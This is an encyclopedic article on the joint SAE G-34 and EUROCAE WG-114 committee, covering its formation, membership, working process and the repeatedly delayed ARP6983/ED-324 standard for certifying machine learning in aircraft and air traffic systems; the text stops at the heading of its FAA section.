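# SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114: the joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation

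## Why and how the joint committee was formed, 2018 to 2020

SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 are two groups of aviation experts that work as a single committee on artificial intelligence (AI) in aviation. G-34 belongs to SAE International, an American standards body, and WG-114 belongs to EUROCAE, a European one. The two bodies announced the groups on 19 June 2019, and the joint committee held its first full meeting in March 2020. Its main task is to write a standard for aircraft and air traffic systems that contain machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from a programmer's instructions. The standard is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

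The committee exists because regulators approve aviation software by a method that machine learning does not fit.

### How an industry standard comes to count with regulators

SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, is an association whose members write technical standards for cars, aircraft and other vehicles. In 2019 it said it offered access to more than 42,000 technical standards and had over 10,000 members on its aerospace committees (SAE International, 2019). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tasked one of these committees, S-18, with turning the industry's agreed safety procedures into a recommended practice, according to SAE International's *Evolving SAE Aircraft Safety Standards* (2023).

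EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, deals only with aviation. It began in Lucerne in 1963 as a forum for technical problems with electronic equipment for air transport. EUROCAE's *Annual Report May 2018* (2019) records more than 270 member organisations and 37 active working groups. Members delegate experts, who work as volunteers, and an elected council approves each new group and standard. Regulators are also members, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had a seat on the council alongside Airbus, Thales and Dassault.

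Neither SAE nor EUROCAE makes law, and the law itself is short and general. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises the European requirement as being that a system must safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. The rule does not specify how a manufacturer must prove this, so the regulator recognises an industry standard as an acceptable means of compliance. A manufacturer who follows the standard has a known way of showing that the product meets the rule. A manufacturer may propose another method, but must first persuade the regulator to accept it.

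The usual example is the standard for software on board aircraft, which RTCA, another American standards body, publishes as DO-178C and EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. EASA recognises it in AMC 20-115D. Before applying the standard, engineers work out what would happen if a given function failed. This determines the function's design assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The level sets how rigorous the development must be. Developers then write requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and trace each line of code back to a requirement that justifies it. They base tests on the requirements and use structural coverage analysis to look for code that does not correspond to any requirement.

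*AFE 87 Final Report* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a study for the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research body at Texas A&M University, says all this supports the claims that the software does what it should and that it does nothing else. The report also points out that safety engineers assume sufficiently rigorous development keeps dangerous design errors out of software, rather than calculating a failure rate as they do for a pump or a sensor. This assumption is easy to overlook, but the rest of the safety case depends on it.

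### Why a trained model does not fit

Vidot and colleagues use the example of a system that finds runways in camera images to show why developers cannot make the link between requirements and code on which DO-178C depends. No written requirement can cover every way a runway may look in all weather and light and through every sensor's quirks, so developers collect images, perhaps millions of them, and train a model on them. The trained model is a large mathematical expression full of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can trace an individual weight to the requirement it implements. The usual checks also cannot rule out unintended behaviour that the model picked up from mislabelled or biased data.

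Redman and colleagues rejected the idea that training data can serve as the specification, at least for the technology of 2020, because a training set may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the conditions the system will meet. Testing does not solve this problem either. They cited an older argument by Ricky Butler and George Finelli that testing alone cannot practically establish the confidence safety-critical software needs, because failures have to be so rare that no realistic test campaign would run long enough to measure them.

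Mathematical proof looked more promising, though only on a small scale. The Reluplex method had verified properties of collision avoidance networks that each had five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons. Even a network for recognising handwritten digits, a beginner's exercise in machine learning, may have more than 600,000 of the units that make such proofs hard. Later methods were far faster, but nobody had yet demonstrated them on real systems.

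The problem also affects the aircraft as a whole. Designers often run the same program on several independent computers so that a hardware fault in one does no harm, but this does not protect against errors in the program. If a network mistakes a taxiway for a runway, every copy will make the same mistake. Redman and colleagues therefore called the existing guidance "necessary but insufficient". Machine learning still runs as code on a processor, so the old standards apply, but they offer little help in determining whether training produced the right function.

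### From a conference panel to two announcements

In the United States, the first step SAE has made public was an expert panel on AI at its Aerospace Standards Summit in October 2018. SAE's Digital and Data Steering Group then supported the idea of a committee in a strategic assessment, and companies across the supply chain gave their views. EUROCAE was preparing its own group in Europe over roughly the same months. Its council chair, Jean-Christophe Albouy of Airbus, told members in the annual report for May 2018 to April 2019 that EUROCAE was preparing a new working group "in the strategic area of Artificial Intelligence" and had shortened its procedure for launching such groups.

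Both announcements came on 19 June 2019. SAE International (2019) timed its press release to coincide with the Paris Air Show, which ran from 17 to 23 June. Mark Roboff, the new committee's chair, said that the public was taking "a hard look" at automation in flight, and that the standards had to be developed with regulators and "engender the public trust". Aviation Week used the last phrase in its headline, *Aviation AI Panel Seeks Standards To ‘Engender The Public Trust’*. EUROCAE's notice, *New working group* (2019), gave only a statement of scope and a list of objectives.

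Neither SAE's release nor EUROCAE's announcement mentioned the other organization, so each committee appeared to be working alone. The shared date makes coincidence unlikely, but formally the two committees were founded separately, with separate mandates.

SAE's mandate was the looser of the two. G-34 was to evaluate uses of AI in aviation, beginning with systems critical to performing and managing flight, and to propose standards for putting them into service and certifying them. SAE also wanted it to pursue similar efforts in other industries, the car industry among them. It set no deadline and named no document. EUROCAE gave WG-114 four objectives:

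1. to publish, within six months, a technical report setting out the group's concerns about current industrial standards, which would also clarify the scope of later work;
2. to publish technical reports on selecting, implementing and certifying AI, both in aircraft and in ground systems;
3. to act as a forum for the worldwide adoption of AI in aeronautical systems;
4. to help manufacturers and regulators find "common sense approaches" to certification.

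Both texts focus on certifying systems that matter for flight, but EUROCAE's made firmer commitments. It promised a particular report by about the end of 2019, a date the committee missed by more than a year. It also explicitly included ground systems, which mattered later because air traffic control equipment has its own standards and approval route. SAE's phrase about "managing flight" can be read to include air traffic control, but does not mention it explicitly.

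EUROCAE's fourth objective makes the questionable assumption that AI, unlike other avionics software, has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That is not true of the systems the committee chose to deal with first. Once training ends and the weights are frozen, a network performs the same arithmetic every time, so the same input should give the same output. However, nobody can say in advance what the output will be for every input, or trace it to a requirement. EUROCAE's *Annual Report October 2020* (2021) dropped the remark about non-determinism, replaced "common sense" with "appropriate", and narrowed the subject to safety-related products. The group's standing web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, kept the original objectives.

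### Two standards, one, or an extension of the old ones

Once the two groups existed, the founders could have let each write its own standard, had them write one together, or tried to extend DO-178C and related standards to cover machine learning. They do not seem to have published minutes of any formal debate about this choice, but the considerations are not hard to infer because aviation had recent experience with all three options.

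Separate standards would have been the easiest to start, because each body had its own group and procedure and could have written with its own regulator in mind, but manufacturers would later have had to satisfy both. That burden can last for years. For example, EUROCAE's and RTCA's standards for radar altimeters, which measure height above the ground, were not technically identical, and a working group that first met in May 2020 took on aligning them.

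A joint standard avoids that, and by 2019 joint work was already routine. About half of EUROCAE's working groups worked jointly with RTCA and another tenth with SAE, according to Uniting Aviation's *ANC Talks with EUROCAE*, which gives the purpose as global harmonisation. Aircraft makers sell the same aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic, and two parallel committees would have competed for their scarce experts. But reaching agreement takes effort, even on lightning, a much more settled subject than machine learning. EUROCAE's lightning group had just updated its twenty-year-old document on where lightning is likely to strike an aircraft and harmonised it with SAE's version. In its 2018–19 report, EUROCAE credited one member, Bertrand Tagliana, with securing full convergence with the SAE committee and conceded that this was "sometimes not so easy".

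The argument for extending the existing standards was that they were familiar. Regulators accepted them, companies had built their processes around them, and DO-178C already had supplements for particular techniques. The standards could even stay almost unchanged if a conventional monitor, developed to meet them, watched the machine-learning component and switched to a conventional backup when the component strayed outside safe limits. Redman and colleagues thought such designs could keep a system adequately safe if the monitor caught the problem fast enough. But they also recognised that the monitor needs a conventional way to tell safe behaviour from unsafe. Much of the industry's interest in machine learning was in functions that conventional software could not perform at all, and for which there may be no conventional backup.

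The FAA was also sponsoring work on a more radical proposal, the Overarching Properties, which would replace detailed prescriptions with three things an applicant must argue for any technology: that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system carries it out correctly, and that any part not needed for it is harmless. Redman and colleagues found that this approach framed the problem well for machine learning but did not make it easier to solve. An applicant would still have to show that a trained model was correct, and the industry had no accepted method for arguing how much confidence such a case deserved.

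The founders did not have to decide at once whether to extend the existing standards, because the first report was meant to answer that question. According to SAE International's page for the report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee had to establish how and why existing standards could not be relied on before it offered a means of compliance. The result was a compromise between a fresh start and an extension. *EUROCAE WG114*, a set of slides by three of the group's leaders (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), places the future standard between the established standards for whole systems, which stay above it, and those for software, including DO-178C, which stay below it. The new standard covers the layer where the model is developed. This seems the sensible choice, given that the old standards fail at the training stage and hold up fairly well elsewhere,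 though the new standard has to fit with several standards that other committees maintain.

### When the groups joined

WG-114 held its kick-off meeting at the end of August 2019. EUROCAE's annual reports date the group's creation to August, presumably because of that meeting, while Gabreau and colleagues date it to June. Their slides also describe WG-114 as "a joint group with SAE G-34", which could suggest that the joint committee dates from 2019, but they give no separate date for the joining. The first joint plenary was in March 2020, according to *AI in aviation* (2024), which Olivio wrote as the committee's vice chair. The two groups may well have planned to work together from the start, but there is no firm evidence that they met as one body before that plenary.

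G-34 and WG-114 joined through a working arrangement under a general Memorandum of Cooperation between their parent organisations, SAE and EUROCAE. No public agreement specific to the two groups appears to exist. The parent organisations signed the memorandum at an SAE conference in Seattle in 2015, upgrading an existing cooperation agreement, according to EUROCAE's *Broadcast* (2015). EUROCAE still listed SAE among its agreement partners in 2019. Nothing suggests that the two groups legally merged. Each still belongs to its parent body, and their joint documents carry both an SAE number and a EUROCAE number.

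The AVSI study, known as AFE 87, ran alongside this work and contributed to it. Its members came from Airbus, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Embraer, GE Aviation, Honeywell, Saab and Thales, and the FAA and NASA also took part. They reviewed more than 150 papers, found little research on assuring the safety of machine learning, and expected its first uses in commercial aviation to be systems that stop learning before they enter service. The report, dated 7 May 2020, called on standards bodies to set objectives for curating training data, training models, arguing the safety case and using simulation. By then, according to Redman and colleagues, the EUROCAE group was "now working jointly with G-34". They added that project members had encouraged the creation of such committees. At least two of those members, Paula Olivio of Embraer and Radek Zakrzewski of Collins, later held office in the joint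 committee.

Their report also notes that RTCA, the American publisher of DO-178C, had issued a call for interest in forming its own AI committee, which might have added another group to the field.

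## Who takes part and how the committee works

By February 2021 more than 500 engineers, researchers and AI scientists had joined the committee, according to Gabreau and colleagues. They came from aircraft makers including Airbus, Boeing, Dassault and Embraer, suppliers including Thales, Safran and Collins Aerospace, and the chip makers Nvidia and Intel. Airlines, smaller firms, and makers of engines, drones and electric air taxis also took part. Universities contribute too. EUROCAE has published video interviews with committee members, including Zamira Daw of the University of Stuttgart, Alexis de Cacqueray of Airbus and, in March 2025, Steve Beland of Boeing and Darren Cofer of Collins.

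Four aviation regulators sent people: EASA, the FAA, Brazil's National Civil Aviation Agency (ANAC) and Transport Canada Civil Aviation (TCCA). So did NASA, the US Department of Defense, the European Defence Agency and Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe. The committee wanted regulators involved from the start because it needs them to accept the finished standard.

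Far fewer people come to the meetings. Embraer hosted a plenary, a meeting of the whole joint committee, in São José dos Campos from 5 to 8 December 2023. On average, about 40 members attended in person and more than 100 online, according to Olivio's article in SAE's magazine, SAE Update (2024). Total attendance was little more than a quarter of the 2021 headcount.

SAE's different classes of participant may explain part of the gap. According to *SAE Aerospace Standards* (King, 2026), voting members can read every draft and must attend meetings and vote. Liaisons coordinate with governments, other associations and other SAE committees. People on the mailing list receive news of meetings, but not of drafts or ballots. Gabreau and colleagues do not say which classes they counted.

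Olivio's article calls the officials from EASA, ANAC and the FAA "authority liaisons". If the term has its usual SAE meaning, they advise on drafts but do not vote, though G-34's list of voting members does not appear to be public. The regulators have a more formal position in EUROCAE, where EASA sits on the council and the FAA is a full member.

### The officers, and why air and ground share the chair

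Mark Roboff, the first chair of G-34, still held the post in November 2022 while at SkyThread, according to SAE Update's *SAE standards key in advancing urban air mobility* (2022). No later public document appears to name a G-34 chair, so it is unclear who leads the SAE side now. Paula Olivio of Embraer was vice chair of the joint committee in early 2024.

Christophe Gabreau of Airbus and Béatrice Pesquet-Popescu of Thales co-chaired WG-114 in February 2021, when Fateh Kaakai, also of Thales, led a subgroup. By mid-2025 EUROCAE listed Kaakai and Sandrine Serres of Airbus as chairs. The group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed both as chairs in October 2026. The page also names Radoslaw Zakrzewski of Simmonds Precision Products as secretary and David Redman of AVSI, lead author of the AFE 87 study, as document editor. Tri Thuc Nguyen of EUROCAE's staff manages the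 group's programme.

Both pairs of co-chairs came from Airbus and Thales, which fits the committee's policy of balancing airborne and ground interests in its leadership. Airbus builds aircraft, and Thales supplies air traffic control equipment, though Thales also makes avionics, so the division is not exact.

The committee needs both kinds of expertise because aircraft and ground systems are approved differently. Aircraft developers use ARP4754 (ED-79 in Europe) for the whole system and DO-178C for software. For European air traffic systems, EU regulation 2017/373 takes the place of ARP4754. The software standards are DO-278 (ED-109) and ED-153, which use their own scales, AL and SWAL, instead of design assurance levels. A requirement in the new standard therefore has to make sense in both frameworks. Most of the committee's best-known members build aircraft or aircraft parts, so without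 a ground co-chair, air traffic control could easily have been neglected.

### How a draft becomes a standard

The drafting happens in subgroups, of which EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* lists six.

| Subgroup | Subject |
|---|---|
| SG-1 | Airborne and ground applications |
| SG-2/3 | The machine learning development lifecycle |
| SG-4 | Implementation and verification |
| SG-5/7 | System-level and safety questions |
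| SG-8 | Human factors |
| SG-9 | Information security |

SG-2/3, SG-4 and SG-5/7 each draft their own part of the standard. The double numbers presumably come from mergers, since Gabreau and colleagues referred to SG3 and SG5 as separate groups in 2021.

In 2021 SG3 had a method for deciding what the standard should require of developers. Its members would first agree on a general sequence of steps for developing a model, then list the errors that could enter at each step and work out the worst credible effect of each error on the finished model. They would write an objective only if that effect could harm safety. The objective would require developers to prevent the error or catch its results, and it would be stricter at higher assurance levels. Mislabelled training images, for example, could make a model less accurate, so the method would probably produce an objective about checking labels.

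This is a sensible way to keep unjustifiable requirements out of a standard. But SG3 had to judge the effects against safety objectives from SG5, so it could not finish until SG5 had settled them.

SG-8 and SG-9 cover subjects that the committee left out of the first issue of the standard. SG-8 studies what end users need from AI systems, according to the committee's slides for an FAA meeting (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). It planned to pick some use cases, identify the concerns they raise for the people involved, and analyse how far development assurance can address those concerns. WG-114 approved the creation of SG-9 at its July 2025 plenary. SG-9 covers security both when a system first gains approval and later in service, and it planned to start by looking for gaps in how security concerns are handled. Each subject is to have its own report, and EUROCAE still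 listed both reports as drafts in October 2026.

Leaving out human factors made the first issue more manageable, but the subject overlaps with questions the committee had already raised. In their 2021 slides, Gabreau and colleagues pointed out that a model's behaviour has to be explained meaningfully to data scientists, pilots, controllers, regulators and accident investigators, who do not all need the same explanation.

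Plenaries bring the subgroups' work together. At a plenary in Brazil, members reviewed the draft that was about to become version 5B and tried to resolve the remaining disputes. They also heard how its objectives compared with those in EASA's guidance on machine learning. In summer 2025, Eurocontrol hosted a plenary in Brussels, where the committee finalised Draft 7, as reported in Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification*.

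It is unclear how often plenaries take place. SAE Update calls the Brazilian meeting the "24th official plenary", but Olivio dates the first joint plenary to March 2020 and labels the Brazilian one "Q4/2023". Quarterly plenaries would total 16 over that period, whereas 24 would mean one about every two months. The 24 may include extra sessions, or meetings that G-34 or WG-114 held before they joined, but the article does not explain the count.

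Once a draft is mature, SAE puts it to a ballot. According to King, the committee vote lasts 28 or 14 days. Members check the draft's technical accuracy, and their votes show whether the industry agrees with it. The drafters then have to address the members' comments, which can take much longer than the vote. The first ballot on ARP6983 drew about 1,800 comments. The draft also has to pass a 28-day ballot of SAE's Aerospace Council, which oversees all of SAE's aerospace standards.

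Anyone can comment on a draft during EUROCAE's open consultation, which involves no vote. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) explains that commenters read the draft online and fill in a form, and that non-members can register for access to the consultation alone. The ED-324 consultation opened on 1 August 2025 for 45 days, which was rather short for a new kind of standard, and much of that time fell in the European summer holidays. Later that year, EUROCAE allowed three months for comments on a revision of its standard for environmental tests of airborne equipment, citing the document's importance to the industry.

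WG-114 then resolves the comments and prepares a final draft, which goes to EUROCAE's council for approval. For the year to April 2026, the council's 19 members included Collins, Honeywell, Safran, Eurocontrol and several air traffic service providers. A separate Technical Advisory Committee monitors the working groups and tries to keep them from duplicating work at RTCA or SAE.

Because SAE and EUROCAE intend to publish the same text, a change that satisfies one side's commenters also has to satisfy the other's. The schedule they presented in August 2025 therefore included a second SAE ballot after the European consultation, in which SAE's members would vote on a text that took account of both sets of comments.

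### Links with other committees

The joint committee depends on several other groups, and its new standard has to fit with theirs. EUROCAE's WG-63 and SAE's S-18 maintain the standards for aircraft systems and their safety assessment, and WG-117, working with RTCA, maintains those for software. The committee can consult EUROCAE's WG-72 and SAE's G-32 on security, and SG-8 planned to involve two SAE groups, G-10H and S-18H, on human factors.

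Some of these related groups are revising their own documents. In 2024 EUROCAE set up WG-128 to work with RTCA on revising DO-254 (ED-80), the 2000 standard for airborne electronic hardware. The new machine learning standard relies on DO-254 for the hardware that runs a model, and EUROCAE does not expect the revision until 2028. The joint committee may therefore have to update the new standard's references soon after publishing it.

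In 2021, Gabreau and colleagues also listed contacts with other organisations, including the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI standards, the French research programme Confiance.ai, the standards body ASTM, and JARUS, a group of authorities that develops rules for drones. Not all of these contacts were active.

### The case for consensus, and its costs

EUROCAE (2025) argues in its work programme for 2026 that when a regulation exists, industry and the standards body together "effectively write" the means of complying with it. The people who build the technology can then keep the details up to date. There is a good case for this, because engineers at Airbus or Thales know which checks are feasible on a real project, and officials from EASA or the FAA know what evidence they would need. If they disagree, it is better to find out over a draft than after a company has spent years on a product.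 Olivio's article credits the committee with resolving "conflicting views" over several years and says that the regulators strongly backed the results. However, this is an officer's account in SAE's own magazine, and such backing is not formal acceptance.

One concern is that manufacturers are helping to write the rules for judging their own products, and that the largest have the most influence. No smaller member appears to have complained of this in public, but large firms do much of the work. In 2021, seven of the ten people on SG3's core team worked for Airbus, Boeing, Dassault, Embraer, Leonardo or Raytheon. This may not be deliberate, since a large manufacturer can more easily spare an engineer for years of meetings than a start-up can. Open consultation is a partial remedy, because a small firm can comment without joining. But by then the main choices are already in the draft, and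 its structure is harder to change than its wording.

The need for consensus may also have narrowed the standard. Olivio's article describes the first issue as a "minimum viable product", a software term for the smallest version worth releasing. The first issue covers only models that stop learning before they enter service, and only functions up to level C, which leaves out the two most critical levels. Limits like these make agreement easier, but SAE International and EUROCAE present them as a safeguard against the uncertainties of a new technology, which would be a good reason for caution even if everyone had agreed from the start.

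EUROCAE's work programme also says that standards can be developed more quickly than regulations in fast-moving fields. The joint committee's experience gives this claim little support. In 2021 Gabreau and colleagues expected to issue the standard in 2022, but it was still a draft in October 2026. The need for consensus is probably not the only cause of the delay, since the technical problems were hard and the experts had other jobs. EASA drew up its own proposal on AI assurance, which refers to the committee's draft, and opened it for public comment while the committee was still working through comments on that draft.

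## What the committee has published, and when

The joint committee issued two reports in its first seven years, both late, and has not yet issued the standard. The table compares the dates it announced with what happened. Future dates come from EUROCAE's page for the working group as of October 2026.

| Document | Earlier targets | Issued, or latest target |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of Concerns (AIR6988 / ER-022) | December 2019 | Issued 30 April 2021 |
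| Taxonomy (AIR6987 / ER-027) | 2021 | Issued 12 December 2024 |
| The standard (ARP6983 / ED-324) | Autumn 2022; second quarter of 2025; June 2026; third quarter of 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Human factors (ER-043) | Second quarter of 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Information security | – | 31 December 2026 |
| Use cases (AIR6994) | Second quarter of 2026 | 30 June 2027 |
| Supporting information for the standard | – | 30 June 2027 |
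| Reinforcement learning | – | 30 June 2027 |

### The Statement of Concerns

*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* came out on 30 April 2021, about sixteen months after WG-114's original deadline. That six-month deadline was never realistic, and it passed before the two groups held their first joint plenary.

SAE International's page for the report gives that date, and the committee repeated it in its August 2025 slides for the FAA. EUROCAE's page gives 31 December 2020 instead. The same page dates the Taxonomy to 31 December 2024, although EUROCAE announced that report on 12 December, so the page's dates may be rounded. Rounding would not explain the different year, though. Perhaps the group finished the text in 2020 and it was published a few months later. April 2021 is the safer date.

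For the report, members compared a typical way of developing machine learning with the main standards for aircraft systems, software, hardware and air traffic equipment. They concluded that these standards do not give enough confidence on their own, as the AFE 87 study had found a year earlier. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists six concerns from the report. Most of them arise because training data takes the place of written requirements. A less obvious concern is that engineers describe a model's performance in probabilities, but the model has to work with conventional aircraft systems whose behaviour is fully specified. The safety assessment, monitoring during operation and logs therefore have to account for the uncertainty.

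The report also surveys AI techniques, describes proposed uses in the air and on the ground, and sets out a plan for developing the future standard in stages, as the aviation news outlet AIN (2021) reported that summer. According to EUROCAE's technical work programme, *TWP 2026* (2026), writing the report also helped WG-114 and G-34 reach a common understanding of the techniques and organise the work ahead. This probably took up some of the extra sixteen months.

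### The Taxonomy

The committee planned its second report, the Taxonomy, for 2021 and issued it on 12 December 2024. The 25-page report classifies the AI techniques that aircraft and air traffic systems might use, and covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. SAE International says the report does not provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations. SAE also calls it "a scenario builder for AI technologies" but does not explain the phrase.

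In the joint announcement by SAE and EUROCAE (2024), David Alexander, SAE's senior director of standards, called a common language "an essential step" for industry and regulators. The standard will apply only to certain kinds of machine learning, so a manufacturer and a regulator need a common language to agree on what kind a given model is.

Still, three years is a long delay for a short classification with no requirements, and no participant seems to have explained the delay in public. The same experts may have been busy with the standard, or the Taxonomy's terms may have had to match a draft that kept changing, but both explanations are guesses. The delay probably did little harm, since nobody needs a taxonomy to get a product approved.

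### Drafts, ballots and moving dates

In 2020 the committee aimed to publish the standard in autumn 2022. By 2024 the target was the second quarter of 2025. The committee could not meet that target because SAE's first ballot on the draft, which ended on 7 April 2025, left it with about 1,800 comments to deal with.

The August 2025 slides by SAE International and EUROCAE give the number of comments but not how members voted. The committee was still working through the comments when EUROCAE opened its consultation on Draft 7 on 1 August. To finish by then, it would have had to settle about fifteen a day, including weekends. Consultation participants were therefore reading a text the committee was still revising for SAE's voters. According to the slides, either process might change the text.

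EUROCAE does not appear to have published a count of the consultation comments. Its annual report for 2025 calls them "extensive". *Broadcast #24* (2026), the April issue of EUROCAE's magazine, reports that they came from industry, regulators, universities and technology providers. Some were "non-concurrence comments", which in standards work usually means that the reviewer will not accept the document until the drafters have dealt with the point. The magazine reports that WG-114 had worked to resolve all of these and reached "robust technical alignment" among the organisations involved.

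The committee had planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026. No public document appears to record whether SAE held it or what the result was. Neither EUROCAE's April magazine nor the WG-114 entry in its annual report, published in June, mentions the ballot, but EUROCAE might leave out SAE's procedures. The later targets would fit equally well if SAE postponed the ballot or if it held the ballot on time and again received many comments.

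In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. By April 2026 the target had moved to the third quarter, and EUROCAE repeated that date in its annual report. By October EUROCAE's page gave a date of 31 December, still listed the standard as a draft and showed no scheduled meetings. The lack of meetings could mean that the main work was over, or only that nobody had updated that part of the page.

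The standard had probably not come out by November either. *NEWSblog September 2026* (Taylor, 2026) announced EUROCAE's newsletter for that month, and none of the six news items shown alongside it was about ED-324. A similar list that EUROCAE displayed in November didn't mention it either. Such short lists prove little, but EUROCAE is unlikely to have published its first AI standard without announcing it.

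The target publication date has slipped by a little over four years, from autumn 2022 to the end of 2026. By 2024 it had already moved by about two and a half years. It moved by roughly another year up to August 2025, but by only six months in the fourteen months after that. The committee therefore seems to be getting closer to publication, though it has underestimated the remaining work every time.

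### How the first issue became so narrow

The draft's central concept is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. Developers treat it as a single unit when they show that it is safe. It can contain whole pieces of software and hardware, or be part of a single piece of either.

Developers follow the new standard to set requirements for the constituent, prepare its data, train the model and check the result. They then implement the model under the existing software and hardware standards. They must also check that the implemented model still performs as it did after training, because aircraft computers are much more limited than the ones used to train it. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare the extra layer added by the new standard to DO-297 (ED-124 in Europe), which covers computers shared by several aircraft functions.

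In 2019 SAE and EUROCAE asked for work on AI in general. The committee's Statement of Concerns already concentrated on machine learning. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) told a system safety mailing list that by August 2023 the committee had narrowed the first issue to offline supervised learning, which means training a model on labelled examples before it enters service.

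The draft also covers nothing above design assurance level C, or AL 3 and SWAL 2 for ground systems. Developers cannot use it for a function that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. Level C covers failures that would, for example, significantly increase the crew's workload or reduce safety margins. A camera system that landed an airliner by itself would almost certainly need a higher level.

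The two limits seem to have different origins. The committee had proposed developing the standard in stages in 2021, so it makes sense that it began with one familiar technique. On levels A and B, however, Bezzecchi and colleagues write that there is "no agreement yet" on guidance. They describe the limit as the outcome of a consensus process that includes regulators. Bezzecchi's co-author Darren Cofer is a member of the committee. EASA would not accept machine learning at those levels at first anyway, which Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques.

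SAE Update (2024) called the first issue a "minimum viable product", which suggests that the committee limited its scope deliberately. That seems fair for the choice of technique, but the assurance levels were also limited by what the members could agree on. The standard still fell behind schedule despite the narrower scope, though a wider one would presumably have taken even longer.

### A new number and new titles

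The draft was originally called AS6983. StandICT.eu's entry for it in a European database of standards, *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, still uses that number. SAE uses AS for an aerospace standard and ARP for an aerospace recommended practice. Pai was already calling the draft ARP6983 in August 2023, when it did not yet have a EUROCAE number.

No source seems to explain the switch. ARP4754 and ARP4761, the main documents on developing aircraft systems and assessing their safety, also have the ARP prefix, although a recommended practice sounds weaker than a standard. Regulators accept ARP4761 as a means of compliance, according to the glossary of the aviation news site The Air Current. The new prefix probably groups the draft with these documents and does not lower its standing.

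The title has changed more often:

- The StandICT.eu entry has "Process Standard for Development and Certification/Approval of Aeronautical Safety-Related Products Implementing AI".
- EUROCAE dropped "Safety-Related" from the title it used for the consultation in August 2025.
- In their slides that same month, SAE International and EUROCAE called the draft "Development and Assurance guidelines for Aeronautical Systems and Equipment Implemented with Machine Learning".
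- By June 2026 EUROCAE had replaced "guidelines" with "considerations".

EUROCAE was slow to use the new title consistently, and its magazine still printed the old one in April 2026. Again, there seems to be no public explanation for the change. "Machine learning" is more accurate than "AI", given what the document's first issue covers. The committee may have dropped "certification" to acknowledge that approval is up to the regulators. "Considerations" may follow DO-178C, whose full title begins "Software Considerations".

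### What is due later

In April 2026 the human factors subgroup was finalising its report for publication by the end of June. The target for that report, and for the one on information security, is now the end of the year.

The delay to the use cases matters more. They will show how to apply the standard to different kinds of product, and in August 2025 the committee planned to publish them in the second quarter of 2026, at about the same time as the standard. They are now due on 30 June 2027, as is a report of supporting information. If the standard comes out at the end of 2026, its first users will have neither for six months. That will probably be hardest on small companies that have not had anyone on the committee.

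The committee also plans a second issue of the standard to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The report due in June 2027 will only identify the gaps between that technique and the first issue. The Statement of Concerns identified the gaps between machine learning and the older standards, and more than five years later the standard meant to fill them was still a draft. The second issue could therefore be years away, though the committee would be extending a text it had already agreed. None of the documents on EUROCAE's list appears to be specifically about levels A and B.

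### Why it has taken so long

No participant seems to have published a full account of the delays, though statements from SAE and EUROCAE point to disagreements among members and the large number of comments.

Another likely cause of the delay is that EASA's guidance changed while the committee was drafting. According to EUROCAE's magazine, the committee developed the draft in line with EASA's concept papers, which set out what the agency expects from applicants who use machine learning. EASA published the first in 2021 and a second, broader issue in March 2024. Each time, the committee would have had to compare its objectives with EASA's again. No participant has publicly said that this caused delay, but it must have added work.

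Aviation standards often take this long. In the same issue of EUROCAE's magazine, Linda Lavik, chair of its working group on satellite-based landing systems, recalled that one standard for ground stations took about a decade. By that measure, seven years is not especially slow, and the original plan to finish about three years after the committee's founding was too optimistic.

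## Whether regulators will accept the standard

Manufacturers will gain little from following ARP6983/ED-324 unless regulators recognise it as a means of compliance. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have promised to do so, although officials from both have followed the drafting. EASA initially wanted guidance in place before it approved anything, while the FAA wanted to learn from real applications before it wrote general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, call these approaches "standards-first" and "applications-first".

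### EASA: guidance first

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and aimed to approve a first application by 2025. Lopez (2021), in *Certification of AI systems by 2025*, asked whether that goal was "utopia or reality".

The concept papers that followed are a stopgap until an industry standard exists. Their central idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to cover training. Developers take planned steps to find and correct errors in the way a model learns, and they have to show that the finished model performs well enough. In practice, an applicant has to:

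- set quality requirements for the data, and check the data and its labels against them;
- test the model on data kept separate from the training data;
- put a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs;
- show that moving the model to the aircraft's computer does not degrade it;
- keep records that link each version of the model to its data and training run.

EASA sorts AI systems into three levels by how much of the work people still do. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work in a team with one, and Level 3 systems are "advanced automation". These levels are separate from design assurance levels. At first, EASA will accept only offline supervised learning, and nothing at assurance level A or B. The committee's draft has the same limits. EASA also will not let a developer claim a lower assurance level because the model is only a small part of a larger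 system.

EASA's concept papers still leave developers with a lot to work out. For example, developers have to define the conditions in which the system and the model will operate, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that EASA does not tell them how. A detailed industry standard could fill gaps like this.

### The FAA: applications first

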